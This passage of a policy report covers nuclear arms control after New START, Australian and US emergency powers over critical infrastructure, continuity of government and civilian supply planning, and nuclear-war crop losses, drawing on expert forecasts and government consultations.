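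Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the decision to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, in a speech circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He accepted that inspections and data exchanges had been useful, but noted that New START did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range weapons, its new nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, or any Chinese weapons. He said China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and that the United States was now free to expand its forces.

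DiNanno is right that a treaty with Russia alone leaves out China's growing arsenal. But this is a weak reason for refusing a one-year extension, because even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be fewer than the 1,550 that New START let each side deploy. The United States would have given up little by accepting Putin's offer, and negotiators would have gained time. The better objection is that, without inspections, the United States could not have been sure Russia was complying.

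China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. If the United States will not sign an agreement without China, Beijing can in effect block limits on Russian weapons too.

US-Russia arms control talks had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Croucher (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev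 had said the same about nuclear war in 1985.

### What Congress has proposed

The defence bills for fiscal 2027 mostly prepare for a larger and more varied arsenal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), the Senate committee's version would authorise two new theatre-range nuclear weapons, one surface-launched and one air-launched. That version also calls for a briefing on reopening submarine missile tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with New START.

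The House committee's version would raise the required production capacity for plutonium cores to 180 a year by 2050, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Both versions would bar the Pentagon from cutting its deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level. The alert rule is unwise because it would prevent a president from giving crews more time to check a warning, even under a reciprocal deal with Russia.

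The provisions on reducing risk are much smaller. The House committee wants a report on efforts to engage China and a briefing on protecting nuclear systems from hackers and drones. The Senate committee wants a briefing on reducing risks with both Russia and China. The budget request includes $27.4 billion for the Energy Department's weapons work but only $2.4 billion for its work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

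On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. Negotiators may have changed or dropped some of the committees' provisions, and the text is not yet law.

In April 2025 Representative Jim McGovern introduced a resolution urging the United States to halt and reverse the nuclear arms race. It has 38 sponsors, according to congress.wiki's *Urging the United States to lead the world back from the brink* (2025). Back from the Brink, the campaign behind it, also wants the country to renounce first use of nuclear weapons, end the president's sole authority to launch them and take missiles off high alert. The resolution would not be binding even if the House adopted it, and it lapses when this Congress ends in January. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a new version would have a better chance of a hearing.

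### The record of false alarms

In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty chip worth less than a dollar produced two more false warnings. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and found about 150 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way.

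Soviet and Russian systems failed too. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a satellite warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.

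None of these alarms led to a launch. The checks arguably worked, since people compared each warning with other evidence. But most of the alarms happened in fairly calm periods, and Petrov might have judged differently during a war. The cases support failsafe reviews more strongly than they support any estimate of how close the world came to disaster. For example, a review in Russia before 1995 might have found that launch notices were not getting through.

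Hotlines have a mixed record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. But a link is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Who decides on a launch

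Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The bill would not restrict retaliation, and a president considering a first strike normally has time to consult, so it largely avoids the usual objection to limiting the president's authority, which is that a missile attack leaves only minutes to respond. An objection that is harder to answer is that some allies rely on the threat of American first use to deter a conventional invasion.

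Keeping humans in control of nuclear launches is less controversial. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. Judging by PolicyRisk's summary, the Senate's defence bill appears to restrict the use of AI to decide a launch. Governments also need to test any AI they use in warning systems, because a system that filtered radar data badly could mislead the person deciding whether to launch.

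### What experts expect these measures to achieve

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on two surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network gave to 110 nuclear policy specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. One survey covered risks and the other policies, and participants typically spent nine hours on them in total. Open Philanthropy, which also funds Global Shield and Good Ancestors, paid for the study.

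The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median specialist put the chance at 5 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. Spread over about 20 years, these are roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year, well below Martin Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year. The middle half of the specialists' answers ranged widely, from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

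Participants expected a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, to increase the danger more than any other event in the survey. The median specialist thought that it would quadruple the risk, that fighting between Russia and the United States would triple it, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The specialists gave such an invasion a 25 per cent chance by 2030. The median participant did not expect summits between rivals to change the risk, which is one reason to be cautious about the Shenzhen meeting.

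Williams and colleagues then asked how much each of six policies would change the risk. Participants had to count only what the policy itself would cause, ignoring what its adoption might reveal about relations between countries. The table gives the median answers.

| Measure | Cut in risk: specialists | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
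| Failsafe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint AI risk assessment and a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Treaty against making new material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | No forecast |

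If the effects in the specialists' six estimates were independent, together they would cut the risk by about 65 per cent. The specialists estimated a combined reduction of 50 per cent, which suggests that they expected some overlap. Respondents disagreed most about ending sole authority, which 8 per cent of specialists and 11 per cent of superforecasters expected to increase the risk.

The package does not include a successor to New START, so the study's main result does not measure the value of limits on arsenals. The figures are also opinions about events that nobody has observed. Still, both groups ranked the crisis network and failsafe reviews highest, and these are among the cheapest options. A government can also review its own systems without waiting for anyone else.

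Participants also estimated what a non-profit group could achieve with $500 million to promote each policy. For the crisis network, the specialists thought the money would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 25 per cent. They expected the network to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, so the money would avert at least 8,500 expected deaths:

0.10 × 0.0085 × 10 million = 8,500

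If 4 per cent of those deaths were American, the benefit to the United States would be about $4.8 billion before discounting. Based on the superforecasters' answers, the benefit would be only about $450 million, slightly less than the cost. The United States should probably still fund such an effort, because many nuclear wars would kill far more than 10 million people and Americans would be likely targets in several of them.

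### Does the alliance protect Australia or endanger it?

Australia has no nuclear weapons but relies on the United States to deter a nuclear attack. Supporters of this arrangement argue that an attacker would have to fear American retaliation, and that allies under American protection have less reason to build their own bombs. South Korea and Japan could do so quickly. No American ally has suffered a nuclear attack, but neither has any other country since 1945.

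Critics argue that the alliance makes Australia a target. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, collects intelligence and relays data from satellites that detect missile launches. North West Cape, in Western Australia, communicates with submarines. Kim Beazley, defence minister in the 1980s, later acknowledged that the government had thought such facilities were probably targets but accepted the risk because it believed they made the world more stable.

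Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much hosting the joint facilities reduces the chance of war. If a nuclear war would kill three million Australians anyway, mostly through famine and lost imports, and strikes on the facilities would kill another 100,000, hosting them would save Australian lives on average if it reduced the chance of war by more than about 3 per cent from what it would otherwise be (100,000 ÷ 3.1 million). These death tolls are illustrative, and nobody can measure so small an effect on the chance of war.

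The balance also differs between sites. Early warning from Pine Gap helps American officers recognise false alarms, and the base has helped to monitor arms control treaties. Hosting bombers and submarines doesn't provide those benefits. The United States plans to rotate B-52 bombers through the Tindal air base in the Northern Territory and attack submarines through HMAS Stirling, near Perth, a city of more than two million people. Australia should therefore decide on each facility separately.

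Australia will soon need to decide whether to accept US submarines carrying nuclear weapons at the HMAS Stirling naval base. Both US defence bills would fund a nuclear cruise missile that the US Navy plans to carry on attack submarines in the 2030s. A 1985 treaty bars Australia from letting anyone station nuclear weapons on its territory, but allows visits by ships that carry them. The Australian government could ask now for an assurance that submarines rotating through the base will not carry the missile. The US government would probably resist, because it usually refuses to say which vessels have nuclear weapons.

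### The ban treaty and quieter diplomacy

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids members to possess nuclear weapons or help anyone use them. In 2018, the Australian Labor Party adopted a policy of signing it, on a motion from Anthony Albanese, who is now Prime Minister. The policy sets conditions, including effective verification and work towards universal support, and Australia has not signed.

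If Australia signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, it would strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons. New Zealand and the Philippines have both joined. But Australia would have to give up American nuclear protection and probably change what Pine Gap and North West Cape do. Signing might also damage the alliance with the United States, which suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand after that country barred nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so Australia's signature would do little in the near term to make nuclear war less likely.

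Diplomacy on risk reduction is a better first step because Australia could begin it without settling the argument about the alliance. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) argues that countries without nuclear weapons should have a voice in these discussions. Australia has useful experience. It brought the nuclear test ban treaty to the UN General Assembly for adoption in 1996, and it hosts many of the stations used to detect secret tests. It could also ask the United States for a joint failsafe review of the warning data that passes through Pine Gap.

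Helping to pay for the crisis network is harder to justify by the benefit to Australia alone. If Australians suffered 0.3 per cent of the deaths, the $500 million (about A$750 million) campaign would be worth about A$150 million to Australia on the specialists' forecasts and about A$14 million on the superforecasters'. If Australia is credited with benefits in proportion to its contribution, it would get back only about 20 cents per dollar, even on the specialists' forecasts. A contribution of A$10 million would pay for itself if the campaign could not go ahead without it, but probably not otherwise.

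## Emergency powers over critical infrastructure

If diplomacy fails, or a solar storm or an engineered pandemic arrives without warning, people could lose electricity, water, communications and food deliveries at the same time. Private companies run many of these services, so governments want legal powers to make them prepare and to direct them in a crisis. Australia's main national powers are in one law, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act), while the United States draws on several older laws and relies more on companies' cooperation.

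### How one failure spreads

Jill Slay, a cyber security specialist who reviewed the SOCI Act for the Australian government between November 2025 and January 2026, listed how the Act's 11 critical sectors depend on each other. Every other sector depends directly on both energy and communications, and these two also depend on each other. Grid operators control distant equipment over telecommunications networks, and mobile towers run on mains electricity, with backup batteries that often run down within hours. A long blackout could therefore disrupt the communications that engineers need to restore power.

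The effects then reach people who still have power. Shops cannot take cards without a working network. Petrol stations cannot pump fuel, so delivery trucks stop, including those carrying diesel for the backup generators at hospitals and water treatment plants.

On 19 July 2024 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1 per cent of the world's total, by sending its customers a faulty software update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. In Australia the outage hit supermarket checkouts, banks, airlines and broadcasters. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) cites the outage as a warning about relying on a few suppliers.

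Shared suppliers make it more likely that many infrastructure operators will fail at once. Suppose ten operators each have a 1 per cent chance of a crippling software failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten operators fail in the same year is 0.01^10, which is practically zero. If all ten use one product that fails everywhere at once, the chance is 1 per cent. The national risk assessment that Global Shield Australia wants could include a search for such shared products.

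### What operators must do before a crisis

The SOCI Act requires operators of 13 classes of asset to write a risk management programme and follow it. The programme must cover physical and natural hazards, staff, supply chains, and cyber and information security. Operators must report on it within 90 days of the end of each financial year, and the regulator can order them to fix a serious deficiency. Operators must also report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it materially disrupts an essential service, or within 72 hours if its effects are smaller.

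Company boards largely vouch for their own programmes. Slay considered this weak assurance and suggested that qualified outsiders check them.

The Minister for Home Affairs can also declare the most important assets "systems of national significance". The government can then require the operator to write a cyber incident response plan, hold cyber exercises, assess its vulnerabilities and send system information to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. All four duties concern cyber security, so the operator of a water system could meet them all without a plan for a month-long shortage of treatment chemicals.

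### Directions and last resort powers

Part 3 of the Act covers dangers that have not yet caused an incident. The Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) describes a data company that lets an offshore contractor with links to a foreign state-owned enterprise into its most sensitive systems. If negotiations fail, the minister could order the company to bring that access back to Australia by a set date.

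Part 3A contains the last-resort powers for incidents that could seriously harm Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The government can demand information from an operator or order it to act. In a cyber incident, it can also send the Australian Signals Directorate into the operator's systems. Before ordering an operator to act, the minister must conclude that the operator is unwilling or unable to respond adequately, and that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

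### Who would decide what in a nationwide outage

Western Australia and the Northern Territory have their own electricity grids, so a nationwide blackout would probably start with something all the grids share, such as software. Suppose a faulty update disables control systems at power and telephone companies in every state, and at first nobody knows whether it is an attack.

| Decision | Who makes it |
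|---|---|
| Isolate faulty systems and start backup generators | Each operator |
| Order power stations to run, or cut some customers off to save the rest of the grid | Mainly the Australian Energy Market Operator |
| Direct police, evacuate people and ration fuel locally | States and territories |
| Lead the national response in a Tier 4 crisis | Prime Minister, with NEMA coordinating |
| Use last resort powers to demand information or order an operator to act | Minister for Home Affairs authorises it; the head of the department issues the order |
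| Send the Australian Signals Directorate into an operator's systems | Minister for Home Affairs, with the agreement of the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister |

What the government may do depends on the cause of the outage. The Act defines a cyber incident as involving unauthorised access, modification or impairment, and an operator normally authorises its supplier's updates. If investigators concluded that the update was an honest mistake, the minister could still order operators to act but probably could not send in the Australian Signals Directorate. In July 2024, all the last-resort powers covered only cyber incidents, so they probably would not have applied to the CrowdStrike outage. Parliament extended some of them to other hazards that November.

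Using legal powers would not have fixed the computers faster, because CrowdStrike and Microsoft, not ministers, knew how to fix them. A minister can do more good by setting priorities that companies cannot agree on, such as whether scarce technicians go first to a telephone exchange, a hospital or a substation.

### Preparing to use the powers

Global Shield Australia calls the last resort powers "untested". It argues that a crisis would leave no time to debate procedure, and that financial, health and telecommunications regulators would all be trying to act at once, alongside emergency management agencies. It wants the department to write an operating framework that covers:

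- the circumstances and warning signs that would lead the government to consider using the powers
- who decides, after consulting whom, and how quickly
- how the powers fit with those of other regulators and the states
- operators' legal rights, including compensation
- how an intervention ends.

The proposal needs no new law. The framework would have public and classified versions, and officials and companies would jointly practise using the powers in scenarios that include several disasters at once.

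Exercises would probably be worth their cost even if they shortened an outage only slightly. Australia produces about A$2.8 trillion of goods and services a year. If a nationwide outage halved output, each hour would cost about A$160 million, though businesses would recover some of that later. Ending such an outage one hour sooner, once every 50 years, would be worth about A$3.2 million a year. That is more than three times what Good Ancestors estimates a national catastrophe plan and its exercises would cost.

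Global Shield Australia also expects frank guidance to encourage operators to improve their own security so that the government never has to step in. But a company that expects a rescue may spend less on backups, so the framework should make clear that intervention does not excuse an operator from penalties for neglecting its risk programme.

Global Shield Australia proposes duties that cover every hazard for operators of systems of national significance. An operator might have to specify the longest outage its customers could tolerate and show that it could keep running for a minimum time after losing a key supplier.

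The government has moved some way towards this. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes replacing the cyber response plan with a plan for keeping the asset running and restoring it after any kind of disruption. But the compulsory exercises would still cover only cyber security, and the proposal sets no minimum time that an asset must be able to keep running during a disruption. It should set one, because an inspector can check whether a water utility can run for ten days without grid power much more easily than whether it is "resilient". Official cyber guidance already includes a figure of this kind, as the Australian Signals Directorate has told operators to be ready to isolate systems for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

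### Data centres and AI models as infrastructure

The SOCI Act covers a data centre only if it wholly or mainly serves government bodies or other critical infrastructure and handles their "business critical data". A centre in Sydney could train an AI model for a private developer, then serve it to power companies, hospitals and thousands of small businesses, and still fall outside the Act. Global Shield Australia wants the Act to cover any data centre that trains or serves frontier AI, whoever its customers are. Thresholds based on computing power or likely harm could exclude smaller sites.

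Ordinary risk plans may miss some of the dangers at AI data centres. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026) lists heavy demand for power and cooling, theft of valuable model weights, and models that act unpredictably. The department's 2026 draft of tougher risk programme rules left out data storage assets. Its later proposals would judge data centres partly by size and significance instead of by their customers, which should cover the largest AI sites. Later rules would set the detailed thresholds.

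Global Shield Australia proposes eventually regulating AI models themselves. It compares AI to telecommunications, which went from a novelty to something the country cannot function without. The rules would apply to a model once many essential services depended on it, customers could not easily switch to another, and an outage would take a long time to repair and do great harm. Developers would then need their own risk programmes and have to report when someone used their model to cause serious harm.

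The case for covering data centres under emergency powers now is stronger than the case for covering AI models. A business that loses access to one company's model can often switch to a competitor's, but a damaged data centre takes months to rebuild. Switching helps less when a model keeps working but gives subtly wrong answers, because operators may not notice for days. Many of the models Australians use run overseas, where an Australian minister has little practical power. The government could more easily control which models Australian power stations and hospitals may connect to their systems.

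The department has proposed a smaller change to the definition of a cyber incident. The new definition would include cases where an AI system authorised by an operator was manipulated or "materially uncontrolled" and caused cyber-related harm. It would still exclude ordinary model errors, so operators might not have to report incorrect advice from a model to a control room.

### The 2026 reforms

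Slay found that the Act had made boards take infrastructure risk more seriously but needed major changes to become simpler and quicker to use. About 70 per cent of the comments her review recorded described the system as complex, confusing or duplicative. Her six recommendations include removing duplicated rules, enforcing penalties, publishing plain-language guides with worked examples, and working towards a shorter Act based on principles. The government accepted them all in principle, then proposed 21 changes to the existing Act and left most of the simplification for later.

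The department had already proposed changes to ministerial directions in March 2026. At present, the minister cannot issue a Part 3 direction without a formal adverse assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic security agency, and must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The department argues that these conditions cause delay and give uncooperative companies grounds for long court cases. Under the proposal, the minister would only have to obtain ASIO's advice, then consider it and whether another regulator could do better. The minister would still have to negotiate in good faith first, and companies could still go to court.

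The proposed bill would also let the minister:

- impose conditions on a company whose ownership or governance creates a security risk
- restrict a risky supplier or product across a whole sector
- delay public disclosure of a cyber incident for up to 120 days, with a ban on trading by insiders.

The maximum penalty for disobeying a Part 3 direction would rise to 2,000 penalty units, according to White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act*. That is A$660,000 at the rate of A$330 a unit set in 2024, and courts can generally fine a company up to five times as much.

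Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Proposed Amendments* (2026) supports the changes but objects that the main directions power would still cover only threats such as espionage and sabotage. The minister could not use it to make operators reduce their dependence on one fragile product before another failure like CrowdStrike's. The new power over suppliers may fill much of that gap. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* describes a power that the minister could use against a material risk to an asset's reliability, even without a hostile foreign owner.

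So far only the tougher risk programme rules have become law. They took effect on 10 June 2026, according to Mallesons' *Proposal to significantly extend and enhance the enforcement of the SOCI Act*, which described the directions amendments as "still awaited". The draft rules required operators in energy, communications, water and transport to map their supply chains and consider failures that could harm the whole country. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment* (2026) shows that the amending rules ceased to be in force in September. This is probably a formality, because Australian law automatically repeals amending rules once they have changed the main ones.

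### What industry objects to

Companies have asked for years when the government would intervene. The Water Services Association wanted clearer triggers in 2020, before the last resort powers became law. In 2025 the security company Exabeam still found the thresholds unclear, and the banks' association asked whom its members should expect to hear from first in a crisis. The department has promised worked examples for the new Part 3 powers. It should also publish examples for the last resort powers, since companies would have far less time to seek legal advice in an emergency.

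The AIIA (2026), which represents technology companies, supports the aim of the directions reforms. The AICD (2026), which represents company directors, accepts directions as a last resort but sees no clear case for expanding "unfettered" ministerial powers. Some companies warned the department that replacing equipment too quickly could itself cause an outage, because engineers need time to redesign, test and schedule the work. The minister would have to weigh costs and effects on customers before issuing a direction, and could let companies make the change in stages.

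The cost of complying with the directions is unknown. The department received 50 written submissions on them, but few included any figures, so it had to hold extra meetings to ask about costs.

The reforms would protect companies from lawsuits if they obeyed a direction in good faith, but this protection would not cover the cost of complying. The electricity market shows why compensation is hard to design. In June 2022, a price cap made it unprofitable for some Australian power stations to run, and the market operator ordered them to generate. Australia avoided blackouts, but critics accused some owners of waiting for an order because it entitled them to compensation. A reasonable rule would have the government pay when it makes a company bear a loss to protect others, but not when it orders repairs the company should already have made.

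### The closest American powers

| Law | What the US government can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Companies to fill government orders first; the government can also allocate scarce materials and pay for new factories | Officials cannot use it to operate a company's computer systems |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Power stations to run and grids to connect in an emergency | Electricity only |
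| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Measures to protect or restore the grid after an attack or during a solar storm | The President must first declare an emergency; each order lasts up to 15 days |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Networks to close or come under government control | Wired networks only in war or under threat of war |

The Defense Production Act is better than the SOCI Act for getting goods produced. A president could use it to give hospitals and utilities priority for transformers, whereas the SOCI Act mainly governs how operators run their existing infrastructure.

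The Australian Signals Directorate can enter a private company's systems during a cyber attack, but no American agency has a general power to do so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, but it normally helps private companies only if they agree. Federal cyber security rules are compulsory for the main electricity grid and important pipelines, while water systems depend much more on voluntary action. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cyber security when they inspected water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued.

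### Whether such powers help

There is almost no track record for evaluating Australia's last resort powers. The Office of Impact Analysis notes that Slay's review also served as the official evaluation of whether the reforms had worked. The review relied on submissions, roundtables and a survey of 89 respondents, which can show how companies experience the law but not how many outages it prevented.

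The evidence for the everyday duties is slightly better. Slay cites a 2025 survey of 330 industrial security professionals in which regulated sites had about as many cyber incidents as other sites, but half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulated sites may be larger and better funded, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

The United States has used its emergency powers more often than Australia, with mixed results. In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the company delivered 30,000 by the end of August. But it had already begun working with a ventilator manufacturer, so the order may have added little. During a record heatwave in September 2022, the Energy Department let several California power plants exceed pollution limits, and the state avoided rolling blackouts. A text message asking residents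 to save power may have helped more, because demand fell by about 1,200 megawatts within five minutes of it.

In May 2025 the US Energy Secretary used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order a Michigan coal plant to stay open, days before it was due to close, and later renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general argued that there was no emergency, and the plant's owner put the net cost of complying at about $80 million by the end of September. Australian companies therefore have good reason to ask for clear rules on when the government can use emergency powers.

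The most encouraging precedent is Australia's electricity market operator, which directs power stations fairly often under published rules, and the companies that run them know how to respond. When it had to take over much of the market in June 2022, it was using a familiar power on a larger scale. Officials using the last resort powers for the first time would lack that experience unless they had practised.

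## Keeping government working and people supplied

Governments need continuity plans because emergency powers are little use if the officials who hold them are dead or out of contact. They also need plans for supplying civilians, because ordering companies to deliver food doesn't help if none has been grown. In the United States, the catastrophic incident annex that the 2022 act requires is to serve as the supply plan. Australia's nearest equivalent is AUSCATPLAN.

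### What the annex must contain

American agencies already share plans for working together after a disaster, such as FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to give each plan an annex with a strategy for protecting civilians' health, safety and welfare in a catastrophe. The U.S. Code lists what the strategy must cover.

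The law doesn't say which basic needs the government should meet, how many people it should expect to supply, or for how long. Three meals a day for 340 million people comes to about a billion meals a day, far more than federal warehouses could provide. A realistic strategy would concentrate on keeping farms, mills, trucks and supermarkets running, and save government rations for places they can't supply.

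The strategy must also explain how federal agencies would work with state, local and tribal governments, the National Guard, police and charities. Yet the act keeps the Senate bill's assumptions that state and local governments may be unable to function and that the armed forces may be too busy to help much. Planners could still meet the requirement by agreeing on more arrangements in advance. For example, a food bank could have standing permission to open a nearby federal stockpile if it loses contact with Washington for two days.

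Congress wants the public to rely less on government relief, so the strategy has to include alerts when the threat is high, information campaigns, and efforts to increase the domestic supply of critical goods. If households had two weeks of food, the government would have two weeks to organise relief, but many poor families cannot afford to store that much. If an alert came late, people would rush to buy supplies and empty the shops. During a nuclear standoff, a rival might also take an alert as a sign that the United States was about to attack. Campaigns in quiet times avoid both problems. In 2024 Sweden sent every household a booklet advising people to prepare to manage for a week.

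The government should seek agreements for allies to provide relief goods and services. Almost any ally could help after an earthquake, but after a nuclear war Europe and Japan would probably be short of food too, so the most useful partners would be grain exporters in the southern hemisphere.

The hardest element is planning for several kinds of infrastructure to fail for a long time. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. *No Place to Hide* cites Ukraine's experience as a reason to value older grids that people can still run manually. A useful annex would identify the substations and pumping stations that must keep manual controls and ensure that enough staff know how to use them.

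The law names transport, communications, energy, health care and water as sectors that may have failed, but doesn't mention agriculture. The list isn't exhaustive, but the law also doesn't require planners to consult the agriculture department, so they could easily treat hunger as a problem of delivering food and have no plan for a failed harvest.

The act defines a "catastrophic incident" broadly enough to include severe disruption in one area, so the department might present an expanded hurricane plan as the annex. The planning assumptions make that harder to justify. The strategy must list the legal powers agencies would use, but the act gives the Secretary no new powers except to coordinate the work.

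### Whether the annex exists

Almost four years after Congress ordered the annex, there is no public sign that the department has written it. It may exist unpublished, because FEMA keeps some sensitive annexes off its public website and gives copies to its partners on request. But an unpublished annex could not do everything the law requires, since the annex is partly meant to tell the public what help to expect.

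Congress set no deadline for adding the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding it, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. If FEMA added the annex in January 2027, the report could arrive as late as January 2029, six years after the act. If the department never finishes the annex, neither the exercise nor the report is required. Congress could fix this by setting a deadline for the annex.

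The exercise should be easy to arrange. FEMA already runs a national exercise every two years with thousands of participants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024). The scenario would need to begin months into a catastrophe, when fuel and food stores are running low, because an exercise about the first few days would mostly repeat what emergency managers already practise.

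Writing the annex isn't enough, as an earlier plan shows. The Department of Homeland Security's *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2004) promised an "accelerated, proactive national response". Hurricane Katrina struck eight months later, and the department never activated the annex, partly because officials thought it was meant for disasters that came without warning. *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, which draws lessons from lobbying governments, cautions that "getting a file in a drawer" can be relatively easy but doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the plan.

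Planners also lack a clear idea of the government's current capacity. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service's *Deployable Federal Assets Supporting Domestic Disaster Response Operations* described the largest disaster that the federal government could handle as "largely unknown". FEMA still had no current strategic plan in August 2026, according to GAO. The annex would be more useful if it stated how many people the government could supply and for how many weeks, even if those numbers were embarrassingly low.

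Australian planners have a similar problem. The Strategist points out that official disaster handbooks acknowledge scenarios beyond the country's "current arrangements, thinking, experience and imagination".

### Keeping the government itself going

Officials distinguish continuity of government from continuity of operations. Continuity of government is the effort within each branch (the presidency, Congress and the courts) to keep performing essential functions through a catastrophe, according to HSToday's *Preparing for a Bad Day*. The eight essential functions at the national level include preserving constitutional government. Continuity of operations is the same effort within a single agency.

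An agency's continuity plan sets out which work cannot stop, who takes over if the leaders die, where staff would go, and which records and communications they would need. For instance, the Social Security Administration could suspend most of its audits for a year, but if it stopped paying pensions, tens of millions of people would soon run out of money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directives*, a Clinton-era presidential directive made FEMA responsible for guiding and assessing these plans across the executive branch.

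Federal guidance has been for agencies to resume essential work within 12 hours and sustain it for up to 30 days. This standard is better suited to an emergency such as a bombing in Washington than to a famine lasting several years. COVID-19 showed that many agencies can work from home for much longer, but only while staff have electricity and internet access.

Agency plans cannot fill vacant seats in Congress. Most state governors can appoint temporary senators, but the Constitution requires elections to replace members of the House. Under a 2005 law, states must normally hold these elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant. An attack that killed most of the House could therefore leave the country without a properly functioning legislature for seven weeks, assuming states could hold elections. A constitutional amendment allowing temporary replacements would solve the problem,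 but would be difficult to pass.

Australia also fills lower-house seats through by-elections. Its constitution lets the Governor-General appoint ministers from outside parliament for up to three months, so a new government could take office before voters had chosen a new parliament. It is unclear whether citizens would accept orders from ministers nobody had elected, so the government should discuss this publicly in advance.

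Carson and Rogers called continuity planning the country's "last line of defense" and wanted the government to use its assessment of catastrophic risk to review these plans. A review would have made sense because a plan designed for a nuclear attack may be useless in a pandemic, when crowded bunkers are dangerous. The act that became law required the assessment but not the review.

Founders Pledge calls the current plans outdated and credits Global Shield with helping to secure a later review. It doesn't say which law ordered the review or which agency was responsible, and no findings appear to be public. The review may still have led to unannounced changes, since governments have good reason to hide where their bunkers are and where their communications are weak. But Congress could publish how many agencies passed a test without revealing either.

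Funding lapses can also interrupt continuity planning. When funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on 14 February 2026, FEMA's continuity office, which works to keep government running through a catastrophe, had to pause training exercises and furlough some of its staff, according to AlertMedia's *The Signal* (2026). Congress could let the office keep operating when other funding lapses.

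### How soot cuts harvests

Soot from cities burning in a war could reach the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and winds spread them around the world. Less light reaches the ground, temperatures fall, rainfall declines and frosts shorten the growing season. Crops can fail even in a mild summer if one frost comes at the wrong time. The worst harvests would probably come two to four years after the war, and recovery could take about a decade. The sulphate particles from a supereruption usually fall out sooner.

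In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues fed climate simulations of nuclear war into crop models. In the models, a war between India and Pakistan that put five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere cut the world's crop calories by about 7 per cent on average over five years. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia that put up 150 million tonnes cut them by about 90 per cent within a few years.

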